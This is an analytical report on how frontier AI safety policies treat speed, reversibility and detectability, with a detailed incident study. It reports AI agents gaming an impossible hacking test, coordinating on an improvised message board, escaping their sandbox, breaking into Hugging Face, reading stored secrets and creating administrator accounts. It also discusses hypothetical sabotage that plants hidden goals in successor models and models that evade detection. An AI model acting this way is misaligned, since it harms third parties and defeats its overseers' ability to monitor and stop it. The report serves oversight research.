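OpenAI can still study capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five criteria. It has a second list for them, called Research Categories, which includes an AI system's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources.

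Persuasion is the most disputed exclusion. OpenAI tracked it in the first version of the framework but dropped it from the second, saying that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. Mowshowitz accepts that society has to respond to many kinds of persuasion but argues that this doesn't relieve OpenAI of responsibility. The first version described a critical level at which a model's content could move almost anyone to act, and it isn't obvious which of the five criteria such a model would fail.

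Time matters more in OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist (which OpenAI calls a leading indicator) or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months in a row (a lagging indicator). OpenAI worries that new dangers could appear faster than its oversight could find and reduce them.

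If OpenAI relied on the lagging indicator and waited three months to confirm a fivefold speedup, it would by then have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace. A leading indicator could avoid most of that delay. OpenAI also has a lower threshold, High, partly so that it will have made significant progress on security and safety research before a model reaches Critical.

### Meta's version of the same test

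OpenAI's framework says that its criteria are partly based on Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework*. Meta's 2026 revision of that policy, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps "instantaneous or irremediable" as one of four criteria, in nearly the same words as OpenAI's. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms "may unfold gradually or be partially remediable" and leaves those to its other safety processes.

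Meta's list of dangers doesn't follow this rule very strictly. It includes large-scale fraud in which AI systems gain victims' trust over many messages before asking for money. This harm builds gradually, and banks could interrupt it. Meta could reply that money sent to a criminal is usually gone for good, which would make each loss irremediable even though the campaign is slow. Whether the fraud fits the rule depends on whether the analyst considers one victim or all of them.

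Meta handles loss of control differently. It defines it as a situation where people lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems and "cannot feasibly regain" it. Meta considers it hard to foresee what catastrophe would result, or when, so it treats the failure of a control as the outcome to prevent and assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow.

In one of Meta's scenarios, AI development accelerates until new capabilities emerge faster than the company can evaluate them. Suppose a full evaluation takes eight weeks and a significantly more capable model is ready every six. The evaluators would fall further behind with each model, even if nobody had been harmed yet. Meta counts this as a failure in itself, which gives it a reason to act while there is still time, without estimating when a catastrophe would happen.

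### Irreversible sabotage and the pace of research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. Two of its four capability thresholds concern reversibility or speed, but it has no equivalent of the instantaneous-or-irremediable test.

The first of these covers AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage "leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". For example, an AI system that helps train its successor might tamper with the training data to give the successor a hidden goal. Engineers could delete the successor and start again if they found the tampering within a week, but if they never found it, the successor might pass the goal on to later models and to the tools that check them.

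Anthropic similarly links reversibility to detection, noting that irreversible sabotage "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage. Whether people can undo the damage therefore depends largely on how quickly they detect the sabotage. This improves on treating reversibility as a fixed property of a harm, because better monitoring can make the same act reversible.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives separate arguments that safeguards are likely to mitigate reversible threats and irreversible threats from AI systems used inside the company. The separation is useful because the two kinds of threat need different safeguards. A monitor that reads an AI agent's logs an hour later may be enough if the agent has only written faulty code. But if the agent can send the model's parameters to an outside computer, a safeguard has to block the transfer before it finishes.

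The other threshold concerns automated research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with "effective scaleup", the growth in computing power multiplied by the growth in algorithmic efficiency. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the effective scaleup is ninefold. At double the rate, two years of progress would fit into one, so the scaleup would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

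The July revision clarified that the overall rate has to double. If AI tools greatly accelerated research but other obstacles slowed it by as much, the threshold would not be met. This makes sense for judging response time, because the time people have to prepare depends on how fast AI improves overall, not on how much AI contributes to the improvement.

The words "or expects" allow Anthropic to act on a forecast. In November 2026, it declared the threshold met based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic, in the document for its newest released model, dated a day earlier, wrote that this model probably did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the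 company's research.

Anthropic doesn't automatically stop development when a threshold is met. Its policy lists safeguards that it plans to adopt alone and more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay its work for the more ambitious ones only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors. It reasons that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones might set the pace. The pause would then give that developer's engineers more time but help everyone else less.

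### OpenAI's framework for legal compliance

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California's law and the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer policy has a lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework and includes incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

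OpenAI estimates "severity and probability" for three of the four risks that the EU Code always requires developers to consider. It also sorts models into capability tiers, which help it decide whether to accept the residual risk. The second of three tiers for cyberattacks includes models that can conduct "long-running stealthy or short-running aggressive" campaigns. Defenders might have months to discover a stealthy campaign but only minutes to stop an aggressive one, yet either ability places a model in the same tier.

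The tiers for loss of control come closer to measuring time-to-respond because they cover detectability. A model in the second tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. In the third, monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control. These tiers cover whether people would notice, but not how long it would take them. OpenAI calls most of the tiers exploratory.

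The fourth risk is harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI's newer policy covers a danger much like the one that the Preparedness Framework dropped. OpenAI has no developed method for estimating this risk and believes that monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand. If so, response time matters more here than for the other risks, because the main safeguard works only after people have started using the model. For example, if a foreign government began using a model to spread false polling information ten days before an election, a monitor that took two weeks to find the campaign would find it only after the vote.

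The framework describes how OpenAI detects, investigates and contains safety incidents but gives no target times for these steps. OpenAI has published some targets elsewhere, including an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity.

Here is how the four policies treat the properties related to time:

| Policy | Property named | How the developer rates it | Decision it affects |
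|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Harm that is instantaneous or irremediable | Yes or no | Whether OpenAI tracks a capability |
| Meta's framework, version 2 (2026) | Harm that is instantaneous or irremediable | Yes or no | Whether the framework covers an outcome |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Irreversible sabotage; pace of AI progress | Judgment for sabotage; a doubling for pace | Which safeguards Anthropic plans and recommends |
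| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Ability to evade detection and control | Capability tiers | Whether OpenAI accepts the remaining risk |

NVIDIA, by contrast, includes numerical ratings for speed and detectability in its risk score.

### Testing early enough to prepare

A policy's capability thresholds can give the developer time to respond, even if the policy never mentions response time. If the developer tests for an easier version of the dangerous task, or sets an alert level below the threshold, it gets a warning while the model is still too weak to do the harm.

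Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, uses early-warning evaluations with alert thresholds meant to show that a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. In the first version, from May 2024, DeepMind aimed to repeat the tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training after the main run).

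Other developers have similar arrangements. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) calls for tests of leading indicators at least every six months, followed by a deeper assessment of models that show signs of dangerous capabilities. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025) sets critical capability thresholds and calls for new tests before major updates to a released model. In China, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross.

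xAI's Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, also deals with the response itself. If xAI learned of an imminent and seriously harmful event, its options would include shutting down the system completely until it had a more targeted solution. This could shorten reaction time a good deal, because engineers wouldn't have to understand a problem fully before stopping it.

Meta gives a model simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If the model reaches a 75% success rate in any category, Meta treats it as high risk and doesn't release it while running harder tests. Slow testing therefore delays the release but doesn't expose the public to an untested model.

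### How large does a safety buffer need to be?

A safety buffer is the gap between a model's tested ability and the dangerous level. To provide this buffer, Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for tests showing that a model's effective compute could grow sixfold before the model reached that level.

Like the safety margin calculated for the EU Code, the buffer has to cover a model's growth between tests and while engineers build safeguards. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the buffer has to be at least

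*g*^(interval between tests + time to build safeguards),

with both times in years.

Suppose effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, and new safeguards take six months to build. A model has just passed its tests with a sixfold buffer, and the next tests are three months away. In the worst case, the developer learns only from those tests that it needs to start building, so the safeguards are ready nine months after the first tests. Effective compute has by then grown by a factor of 9^(9/12), or about 5.2, which is just within the sixfold buffer. With six months between tests, the safeguards would be ready after a year. Effective compute would have grown ninefold by then, and the model would have passed the dangerous level more than two months before the safeguards were ready.

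The same calculation gives a response margin. The window is the time effective compute takes to grow sixfold, detection time is the interval between tests, and reaction time is the six months needed to build the safeguards.

| Growth in a year | Interval between tests | Window | Detection plus reaction time | Response margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 3 months | 9.8 months | 9 months | 1.09 |
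| 9-fold | 6 months | 9.8 months | 12 months | 0.82 |
| 81-fold | 3 months | 4.9 months | 9 months | 0.54 |
| 81-fold | 6 months | 4.9 months | 12 months | 0.41 |

Doubling the rate of progress cuts the window and the margin in half. With tests every three months, the developer would then need a 27-fold buffer instead of a 5.2-fold one. The developer could also build the safeguards before any test showed a need for them. If putting them in place then took only a month, the sixfold buffer would be enough even at the faster rate, as long as tests still took place every three months.

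Anthropic found its original rules hard to follow. Anthropic (2026) lists several shortfalls from the policy's first year, including a set of evaluations finished three days after the three-month deadline. The delay hardly mattered, since effective compute growing ninefold a year would have increased by less than 2% in three days. But Anthropic then extended the interval between evaluations to six months, and at the same rate, effective compute would increase by about 73% in the three additional months.

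Anthropic's reason for the extension was that testing every three months had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. A rushed test can miss abilities that a model already has. If a test underestimates a model by a factor of two, a sixfold buffer is only threefold when the interval begins. Less frequent tests can therefore be safer if they are much more accurate, but Anthropic didn't publish a calculation showing that its longer interval was safer.

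The revised policy, from October 2024, also called for a new assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. Tying assessments to growth brings them forward when progress speeds up. At 81-fold growth a year, a fourfold increase would take about 3.8 months, so the next assessment would come well before the six months were over. The time needed to build safeguards would not shrink in the same way unless AI also sped up that work.

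In the same revision, Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer. In one area, its tests hadn't been designed to establish such a buffer, and the company concluded that the science wasn't mature enough to predict how large a buffer should be. This is a serious problem for the calculation above, which assumes that danger grows smoothly with effective compute. A model might instead gain an important ability suddenly, or a new tool might give it one without further training.

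Anthropic's current policy has no numerical buffer. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report may describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days earlier. Just before a new report comes out, the previous one could therefore be seven months out of date. In that time, effective compute would have grown 3.6-fold at the normal rate and 13-fold at twice that rate. To limit this gap, Anthropic also promises to publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did.

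### What happens when the warning comes too late

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. If a model reaches that threshold before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, the company's Preparedness Framework requires it to halt further development until it has done so.

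OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by August 18 the company had stopped some training for two weeks to strengthen its research environments and monitoring. Its largest planned training run and many other tasks involving Astra were still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that the model met the Critical threshold. This was 25 days after OpenAI's public warning, and the company had used part of that time to build protections it would ideally have had already.

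A pause like this extends the window, and extending it is much easier before a release than afterward. A developer that needs two more months for its safeguards can delay the release by two months. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic similarly paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development.

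However, withholding a model protects the public only if the model can't do harm from inside the company. Axios' *Openai to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that another unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A buffer before release could not have helped, because the time to respond ran out during testing.

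OpenAI responded that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* added that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI said it was working on a framework for this.

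OpenAI has also begun to measure how fast it can stop a model. Its *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This figure excludes the time needed to notice the problem and decide what to do. If staff needed 20 minutes to agree that an alert was real, cutting the 35 seconds to five would barely change the response margin.

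## What does NVIDIA's risk formula show about scoring speed and detectability?

Most frontier safety policies treat speed and reversibility as a yes-or-no question or fold them into a broad tier. NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also releases AI models, assigns them numerical scores. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope et al., 2025) describes how the company rates each hazard from 1 to 64.

The policy has applied since August 2025, and NVIDIA does not appear to have published a newer version. In October 2026, NVIDIA and Microsoft published guidance on open-weight models, but it has a different purpose. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes the guidance as a taxonomy of the risks companies take on when they deploy these models, with evaluations to measure those risks.

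### How the formula works

The formula combines five ratings:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

NVIDIA calls the first part likelihood, the second severity and the third observability. Each rating has a few possible values:

| Part of the formula | Rating | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Frequency | Very low probability 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
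| Severity | Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Severity | Speed of onset | Gradual or cumulative 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Observability | Detectability | Easily detectable 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent fault 2 |
| Observability | Predictability | Localized 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

A latent fault stays hidden until something triggers it. NVIDIA doesn't define its terms for predictability, but "localized" presumably means the hazard arises only in certain places or conditions, so engineers know where to look.

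Suppose an AI agent manages a museum's sound archive, and a bug sometimes makes it erase recordings that have no backup. The loss is permanent and instantaneous, and the fault is latent and occurs at random, so each of these four properties is rated 2. If the probability is low, the frequency is also rated 2, and the score is 2 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 32.

Suppose an online shop's recommendation system gradually starts suggesting winter coats in June. Staff notice it on the shop's front page and fix it the same day. The problem is transient, gradual, easy to detect and confined to seasonal clothes, so each of the four ratings is 0.5. With the same low probability, the score is 2 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 2.

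The 16-fold difference comes entirely from the four ratings other than frequency. Even if the shop's problem had a high probability and the museum's bug a very low one, the bug would still score higher, 16 to 4. Speed and detectability therefore affect the ranking, whereas under the EU Code of Practice a developer can note that a harm is fast without changing its risk estimate.

### Ranking hazards instead of measuring them

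NVIDIA presents the score as a way to compare risks, not as a measurement. Simkin and colleagues write that knowing how risks compare across models and types of harm is far more valuable than knowing the exact size of a single risk, which offers little insight because people perceive risks differently. With a common scale, engineers can, for example, compare a privacy hazard with a safety hazard and decide which tradeoffs to make.

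This is a reasonable aim for a company whose formula has to work for products as varied as a camera that counts shoppers and a general-purpose language model. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, notes in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that NVIDIA's policy emphasizes risks in particular fields instead of focusing only on catastrophes.

The museum's score of 32 therefore doesn't mean that its bug is 16 times as bad as the shop's. The scores still have to put hazards in a sensible order, and multiplying ranks, much as failure mode analysis does, may not achieve that. Some of the formula's other problems come from what the ratings cover.

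### How three controls change the score

NVIDIA's own example is a model that people could use to spread disinformation. The hazard starts with a score of 49, and three controls reduce it to 5. Each control acts on a different part of the formula:

- Blocking toxic prompts reduces the likelihood, because fewer harmful requests reach the model.
- Rate limiting, which caps how many requests a user can make in a given time, reduces the speed of onset.
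- An implicit watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's output, makes the disinformation easier for software to detect.

Linking controls to ratings is the method's most useful feature. It lets an engineer see, for instance, that two controls both reduce frequency and that none addresses speed, which a single likelihood score would not show.

The starting score of 49 is impossible under NVIDIA's table. The 324 combinations of ratings produce only 36 different scores, with none between 48 and 64. A team could get 49 from 4 × 3.5 × 3.5, but each 3.5 would need a rating of 1.5, which the table doesn't include. The number may be a slip or a placeholder, since NVIDIA labels the example a template. The example doesn't give the individual ratings, so readers can't check how the score was calculated.

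Starting from 48 instead, only two sets of ratings allow these three controls to bring the score down to exactly 5. Here is one of them:

| Control added | Frequency | Duration + speed | Detectability + predictability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 + 2 | 2 + 2 | 48 |
| Block toxic prompts | 1 | 1 + 2 | 2 + 2 | 12 |
| Rate limiting | 1 | 1 + 1 | 2 + 2 | 8 |
| Implicit watermark | 1 | 1 + 1 | 0.5 + 2 | 5 |

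In both sets, blocking prompts has to cut the frequency from the highest value to the lowest. This is a lot to expect of a filter, because people can reword a request until it gets through. If the filter only reduced the probability from high to low, the final score would be 10.

How far the score falls with faster or better detection also depends on ratings unrelated to the control. In the table, the watermark divides the score by 1.6. If the disinformation were localized instead of random, the same watermark would divide the score by 2.5, because it would reduce the last sum from 2.5 to 1. Better detection therefore lowers the score by a larger factor when engineers already know where to look, although they may need it most when they don't.

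The score also doesn't show whether a control gives people enough time to respond. Suppose a propagandist needs 10,000 fake posts to swamp a town's online forums and can produce them in a day. With a limit of 500 posts a day, this would take 20 days. If moderators need five days to notice the campaign and remove the accounts, the limit raises the response margin from 0.2 to 4. If they need 30 days, the margin rises only from 0.03 to 0.67, and they are still too late. The limit has the same effect on the formula's score in both cases.

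### The missing size of the harm

NVIDIA's severity term includes duration and speed but not how much harm a hazard does. Suppose a hospital's AI system has two hidden faults. One occasionally deletes a patient's meal preferences, and the other occasionally orders a fatal dose of a drug. Both faults are latent and random, and their effects are instantaneous and permanent, so if they are equally likely, they get the same score.

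NVIDIA partly makes up for this with a separate assessment of the whole product. Before scoring individual hazards, it assigns the product a category from 1 to 5, set by the highest of its ratings for intended use, capabilities and autonomy. Retail is in category 1 and health care in category 3, so the category partly reflects the likely size of the harm.

The category, not the 64-point score, also determines who must approve the product. The head of the business unit must approve category 4 products, while category 5 products, which include frontier models, need approval from an independent committee such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee. Ordinary safeguards don't lower the category, so reducing a hazard's score from 48 to 5 would not let a team avoid the committee.

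The category also depends on autonomy, which is loosely related to response time. An agent that acts without a user's approval is in category 5, and one that acts under human oversight is in category 4. A shop's stock-ordering agent could therefore need the committee's approval if nobody checked its orders before it placed them, even though retail on its own is in category 1.

But the category applies to the whole product, so it is the same for the hospital's lost meal preferences and the fatal dose. An engineer deciding which fault to fix first has to compare the two.

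### Why a lasting harm can tie with a brief one

The formula adds duration to speed, which makes the two interchangeable. A permanent harm that builds up gradually gets 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, and a transient harm that happens instantly gets 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, so the two harms get the same score if their other ratings match.

An AI system that slowly corrupts a town's only copy of its birth records could get the same score as one that freezes a video call for a second. The corruption would take months, so the records need monitoring, and a regular check could save most of them. Nobody could react in time to prevent the freeze, but it hardly matters and may need no response at all.

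Multiplying duration by speed would not break the tie, because 2 × 0.5 also equals 0.5 × 2. The two scales use the same values, and the formula treats them alike. OpenAI's test for harm that is "instantaneous or irremediable" has a similar weakness, since either condition is enough to meet the test.

### Easy to detect but too fast to stop

The formula has no rating for reaction time. A hazard that people notice at once gets a low detectability rating, even if they can do nothing before the damage is complete.

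Suppose an AI trading program starts selling shares far below their market price. An alarm sounds after one second, but the firm's money is gone in 40 seconds and staff need five minutes to shut the program down. The error is localized because it affects only one kind of share.

Another AI system copies a town's paper land records into a database and makes scattered mistakes that clerks don't notice in their daily work. An audit every three months finds the mistakes, and correcting them takes a month. The town shreds the paper originals after a year, which makes any remaining mistakes permanent. Suppose that both hazards have a low probability and equal possible losses.

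| | Trading program | Land records |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 2 | 2 |
| Duration + speed | 2 + 2 | 2 + 0.5 |
| Detectability + predictability | 0.5 + 0.5 | 2 + 2 |
| NVIDIA's score | 8 | 20 |
| Window | 40 seconds | 12 months |
| Detection plus reaction time | 301 seconds | 4 months |
| Response margin | 0.13 | 3 |

The formula ranks the land records above the trading firm, although the town has three times as long as it needs to respond and the firm has about an eighth of the time it needs. That order makes sense for deciding where to improve detection, but it is wrong for deciding where to install a safeguard that works without people.

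NVIDIA's definition of risk is broader than its formula. Simkin and colleagues define the third part of risk, which they call controllability, as a hazard's "ability to be controlled or detected." The formula replaces this with observability, which covers detectability and predictability but not control. Carmakers' controllability classes, by contrast, depend on how many people can avoid the harm.

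Elsewhere, NVIDIA's policy recommends keeping a person involved in high-stakes decisions, partly because this slows automated actions enough for someone to intervene. To shorten a hazard's duration, it suggests rolling a model back to an earlier version, withdrawing it, and holding safety drills for fast-moving emergencies. A quicker response can therefore improve the score indirectly.

This credit is too coarse to show whether the response is fast enough. If the trading firm installed a switch that stopped the program 10 seconds after the alarm, the margin would rise to 3.6. The team might then change the duration from permanent to transient, which would lower the score from 8 to 5. But a switch that took a minute would leave the margin at 0.66, and the team might still call a one-minute fault transient. NVIDIA doesn't specify how long "transient" is, or whether it refers to the fault or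 to the damage.

NVIDIA's terms "rapid" and "transient" are vague enough that two teams could follow the rules and still give the same hazard different scores. Such vagueness is common in AI developers' safety policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 developers for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often relied on subjective words such as "severe".

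### Scores for models that people can download

A control can also lower the score in one setting and do nothing in another. NVIDIA acknowledges that it has fewer ways to reduce risk once a model is available for download. This matters more now than when the policy came out, because NVIDIA said then that it wasn't developing any frontier models, but in March 2026 it announced a coalition to build open, frontier-level ones (NVIDIA, 2026).

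In the disinformation example, the system that runs the model enforces the rate limit. Someone who runs a downloaded copy doesn't face that limit and can also remove the prompt filter. With the ratings in the table above, the score would then rise from 5 back to 30 if the watermark still worked, or to 48 if the user removed the watermark too. NVIDIA would need to score the hosted and downloadable versions separately, because a score of 5 would describe only the hosted one.

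## How long have AI incidents taken to detect and stop?

NVIDIA's formula doesn't include reaction time, and frontier safety policies rarely set a limit for it. Past incidents give some idea of how long people take to notice a harmful AI system and stop it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face has unusually precise dates. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and some of the AI agents in the test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face.

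OpenAI published a technical report that gives the times of many of the events to the minute. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents did, mostly between July 7 and July 13. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for the research group Redwood Research. They did not investigate OpenAI's response, so the times for that response come from OpenAI alone. All times are in UTC.

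The agents were supposed to exploit flaws in software, but some of their tasks were impossible, and many agents looked for a way to cheat. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

Response time should be measured separately for Hugging Face and OpenAI, because the harm to Hugging Face began when the agents got into its systems, while OpenAI could have acted earlier, when the agents first left the test environment.

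### Hugging Face's clock

The first action investigators recovered was at 02:28 on July 9, according to *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, which quotes at length from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The agents were then setting up a base on another company's computers, where Hugging Face had little chance of seeing them. Hugging Face's response time starts at 04:38 on Saturday, July 11, when the agents first extracted internal data from one of its production servers.

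Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, gives the time of detection only as "earlier this week". If that means Monday at the earliest, detection took at least 43 hours. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last recovered action came at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut network access. Detection and reaction together took at most about 57.6 hours, and the reaction probably took no more than 14 of those hours.

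Whether that was fast enough depends on the harm. The table combines times from OpenAI's report and noze's summary. It treats each step as a harm to prevent and shows the time available divided by 57.6 hours.

| What the agents did | Time | Window | Response margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared stolen credentials with other agents | July 11, 05:04 | 26 minutes | 0.01 |
| Ran their first command on a production server | July 11, 16:07 | 11.5 hours | 0.20 |
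| Gained administrator access to several internal systems | July 11, 22:43 | 18.1 hours | 0.31 |
| Downloaded Hugging Face's source code | July 13, 00:50 | 44.2 hours | 0.77 |

If Hugging Face had cut access at noon on Sunday, it would have protected its source code but not prevented the agents from becoming administrators. It would have needed to respond within 26 minutes, early on a Saturday, to stop them from sharing the first credentials. An automatic block might be that fast, but a team that has to wake up and confer probably would not be.

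Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets, and its published software was clean. The response did not necessarily prevent such harm, because the agents may not have been trying to cause it. The attack was also losing strength by then. Many agents' runs ended early on July 12, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. The remaining agents kept working inside Hugging Face's systems until Monday, so the company still had to remove them, but we can't tell from the figures how much further a full-strength attack would have gone in the same time.

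Hugging Face's monitoring caught the break-in by connecting signals from different systems, but it could probably have done so sooner. According to noze, several security tools had picked up signs of the attack, but Hugging Face had not raised the severity of the alerts as it should have. The company has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

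The investigators also lost time when they first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and did in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face now advises defenders to have such a model ready before an incident, which would shorten reaction time without improving detection.

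### OpenAI's clock

OpenAI's clock starts at 00:06 on July 8, when agents in its tests reached the public internet. Here is how long each later step took:

| Event | Date and time | Time since the agents reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first extract data from Hugging Face | July 11, 04:38 | 3.2 days |
| Last recovered action in the Hugging Face attack | July 13, 14:14 | 5.6 days |
| A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI | July 19, 12:03 | 11.5 days |
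| OpenAI starts stopping the test runs | July 19, 17:37 | 11.7 days |
| OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack | July 20 | About 12 days |
| OpenAI reports the related models' workloads shut down | July 23 | About 15 days |
| OpenAI shuts down one more version it had missed | July 29 | About 3 weeks |

OpenAI had a window of 76.5 hours to protect Hugging Face, from the agents' first internet access to the break-in. It began stopping the runs after 281.5 hours, which gives a response margin of 0.27 (76.5 / 281.5). Almost all of the 281.5 hours was detection time, because OpenAI began stopping the runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert arrived.

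The alert on July 19 concerned unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, not the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended almost six days earlier. Hugging Face had announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken in, but it didn't know whose. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

The two companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents on July 20. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had collected and asked Hugging Face for help canceling them. Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled them because of the attack, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

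Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could turn the agents off. Tracing them to OpenAI took about a week from when Hugging Face cut their access, and OpenAI's tests continued for most of that week. If the agents had moved on to a second company on July 14, Hugging Face's response would not have protected it. For an attack by somebody else's AI system, reaction time may have to include the time it takes to find out who runs the system.

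The response took five and a half hours from the alert, far less than the 11 days detection took, but it was still too slow to prevent agents from gaining further access. At 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets that OpenAI had stored. By 16:48, an agent had created a new administrator account, which OpenAI deleted at 00:55 the next morning.

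### Warnings in the weeks before

Response time could also be measured from a much earlier date. Agents wrote their first message to one another on May 12, during training, and first got onto the internet through the same internal software service on May 26. Around that time, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. This was more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

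On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Responders traced it to a run of the same hacking test and found that the agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

The agents then overloaded the software service, which failed late on July 4. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known ways in. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet within minutes of midnight that night.

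Because of these warnings, whether the main problem was slow detection or slow reaction depends on which harm is counted. If the harm is the attack on Hugging Face, detection was the main failure, because nobody at OpenAI knew of the attack until July 20. If the harm is the agents' wider misuse of OpenAI's systems, most of the delay was reaction time. People able to act knew of the misuse by June 27 at the latest, and OpenAI took another 22 days to stop the runs permanently.

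The two readings call for different remedies. Better monitors would help with slow detection but might have changed little on June 27, when a monitor worked but people let the run continue. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and reports that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the importance of the message board. An analyst who recorded only the July 19 alert would miss this, because a detection date doesn't show whether the right people understood what others had found.

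The June 27 decision was harder to get right at the time than it looks now. The agents were being tested on hacking, so the staff expected to see some activity that looked like hacking. Tests of dangerous abilities generally have this problem, because the alarm has to distinguish an agent doing its task from one that has gone beyond it.

### The 30-minute rule

After the incident, OpenAI expanded its automatic monitoring of what models write in their reasoning and do with their tools. It also set times for the steps that follow:

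1. The monitoring system surfaces concerning activity.
2. A notification should reach security and research staff within 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff at any hour.
3. If the paged teams can't conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The third step reverses the decision of June 27. Staff now need to show that an alert is false to continue a run, instead of showing that the run is dangerous to pause it. This will interrupt some harmless experiments, and if that happens often, tired staff may start dismissing alerts too easily. But a pause usually wastes only time and money, so the rule gets the balance about right.

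If the rule had applied to the July 19 alert, staff would have paused the runs by about 13:03, even if the notification had taken the full 30 minutes and they had taken another 30 to decide. That is an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the 956 secrets.

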